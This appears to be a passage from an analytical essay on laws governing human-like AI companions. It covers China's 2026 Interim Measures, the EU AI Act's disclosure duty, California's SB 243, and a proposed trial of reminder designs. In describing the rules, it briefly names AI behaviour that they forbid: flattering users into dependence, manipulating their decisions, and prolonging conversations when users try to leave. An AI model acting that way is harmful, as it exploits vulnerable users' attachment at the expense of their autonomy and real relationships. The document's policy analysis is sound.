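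None of these experiments tested the repeated reminders that some laws now require. A trial could randomly assign users of a companion app to no reminders, reminders that it is an AI, or reminders of how long they have been talking, then measure attachment and how often users accept wrong advice. The three groups would need about 1,170 people in all to detect a small effect. If the same share dropped out as in the MIT trial, about 3,000 people would have to be recruited.

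### China's rules on companions

China has gone furthest in regulating simulated relationships. Five government agencies issued the Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI interaction services on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. The Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 translated all 32 articles in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

The Measures apply to services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, unless these involve such interaction. They therefore probably don't cover a kitchen speaker that gives bad advice about a drug.

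Providers must make clear to users that they are dealing with AI and not a person. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must repeat this prominently, for example in a pop-up window. Providers must also remind users how long they have been talking after every two hours of continuous use. An earlier draft instead required a notice at login and every two hours that the service was AI, according to Scientific American's *China's Plans for Humanlike AI Could Set the Tone*.

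The two-hour reminder may miss some heavy users. Someone who opens an app twenty times a day for ten minutes at a time might never see it, depending on how the provider defines continuous use.

Other articles cover the relationship between user and service. Providers must not flatter users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer, manipulate them into unreasonable decisions, or make replacing human contact a goal of the service. When a user asks to leave, by voice, keyword or closing a window, the service must stop promptly and must not prolong the conversation to keep them there. A reply such as "Already? I was enjoying this" would be hard to defend under that article. Providers must also announce in advance, where possible, that a service is closing, which gives attached users some time to prepare.

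The rules for minors are stricter. Providers may not offer them virtual partners or relatives, and need a parent's consent to offer other companion services to children under 14. They must have a mode for minors with time limits and reminders of reality, and let parents block characters and restrict spending. To apply these rules, providers have to collect users' ages and identify minors while protecting their privacy.

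In the Measures, the government encourages some uses of human-like machines, including companionship for older people, care for children and support for people with particular needs. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) quotes a law school dean, Chen Liang, who expects companies to move away from maximising engagement. The fines alone won't persuade a large company to do that, but the power to suspend a service is a stronger threat. The fines reach 100,000 yuan for serious violations and 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000) if someone's life or health suffers.

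*AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), reports that the companies behind the chatbots Doubao and Qwen announced they would close their custom-character features on the day the Measures took effect. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, links the closures to the characters' long-term memories and fixed roles, which can make users feel they are talking to a real person.

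It is unclear whether the law covers general-purpose chatbots, which can serve as both work assistants and confidants. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, likewise criticise the Measures for vague definitions and for not making clear which companies they cover. They also want the law to define vulnerability partly by users' mental state. This would protect some of the adults most at risk, but providers would need even more sensitive information to identify them.

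Similar rules may soon apply to robots. *China Really Doesn't Want People to Fall in Love With Humanoid Robots* (Serrano, 2026) reports that China's industry ministry announced plans on 2 December 2026 for a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. Robots would have to identify themselves whenever someone switches them on, and give users a one-click way to turn off their emotional modes. The off switch is a good idea because it leaves the choice to users and keeps the robot working. The identification would be less useful to visitors who arrive after the robot has been switched on.

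### Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act covers a much wider range of machines but requires less of them. Under Article 50, companies must design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. That exception makes sense for a website called ChatGPT, but it should apply to fewer phone calls as synthetic voices improve. Gausen and colleagues give the requirement's start date as 2 August 2026 and criticise the Act for offering little guidance on how disclosure should work during a live conversation. Article 5 bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but an ordinary expression of sympathy falls far short of that.

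In the United States, the rules differ by state. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must give clear notice that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a procedure for conversations about suicide. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is AI and to take a break. The law does not cover bots used only for customer service. An older California law, in force since 2019, forbids people from hiding that a bot is a bot in order to sell something or influence a vote.

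In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, 辛 (2026) compares China's draft with the laws of California and New York. 辛 argues that American law treats users as rational people who can decide for themselves how close to get to a machine, and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, while Chinese law treats users as vulnerable. The contrast is real but somewhat overstated, because California also protects minors from harms other than suicide, and China allows adults to have virtual partners.

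The rules can also be compared by which of four errors they address. Human-like cues can mislead users about how reliable a machine is, whether it understands or feels, whether it is human, and whose interests it serves.

| Rule | Error it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| China: notice that the service is AI | Whether it is human | Reliability, feelings and interests |
| China: bans on fostering dependence, manipulating users and obstructing exit | Whose interests it serves, by restraining the company | Reliability, and most expressions of feeling |
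| China: no virtual partners or relatives for minors | Whether it feels, by keeping the product from minors | The same belief in adults; reliability |
| EU: duty to inform users | Whether it is human | Reliability, feelings and interests |
| EU: ban on harmful manipulation | Whose interests it serves, in serious cases | Everyday persuasion; reliability and feelings |
| California: notice and reminders for minors | Whether it is human | Reliability, feelings and interests |

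No rule in the table deals directly with reliability, although misjudging it is what could hurt the person asking about Topamax. Laws on medicines, finance or consumer protection may apply, but they don't concern the machine's manner. A proposal in China's Legal Daily (法治日报), *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案* (2026), would start to fill the gap by having notices explain what a service can't do, what it charges for and, in settings such as counselling, that it has no professional qualifications. This could work, since a similar warning stopped people in Crolic and colleagues' experiment from expecting too much of Jamie. But they read the warning once, just before a single chat. A companion's user who saw it every day would probably stop reading it within a week.
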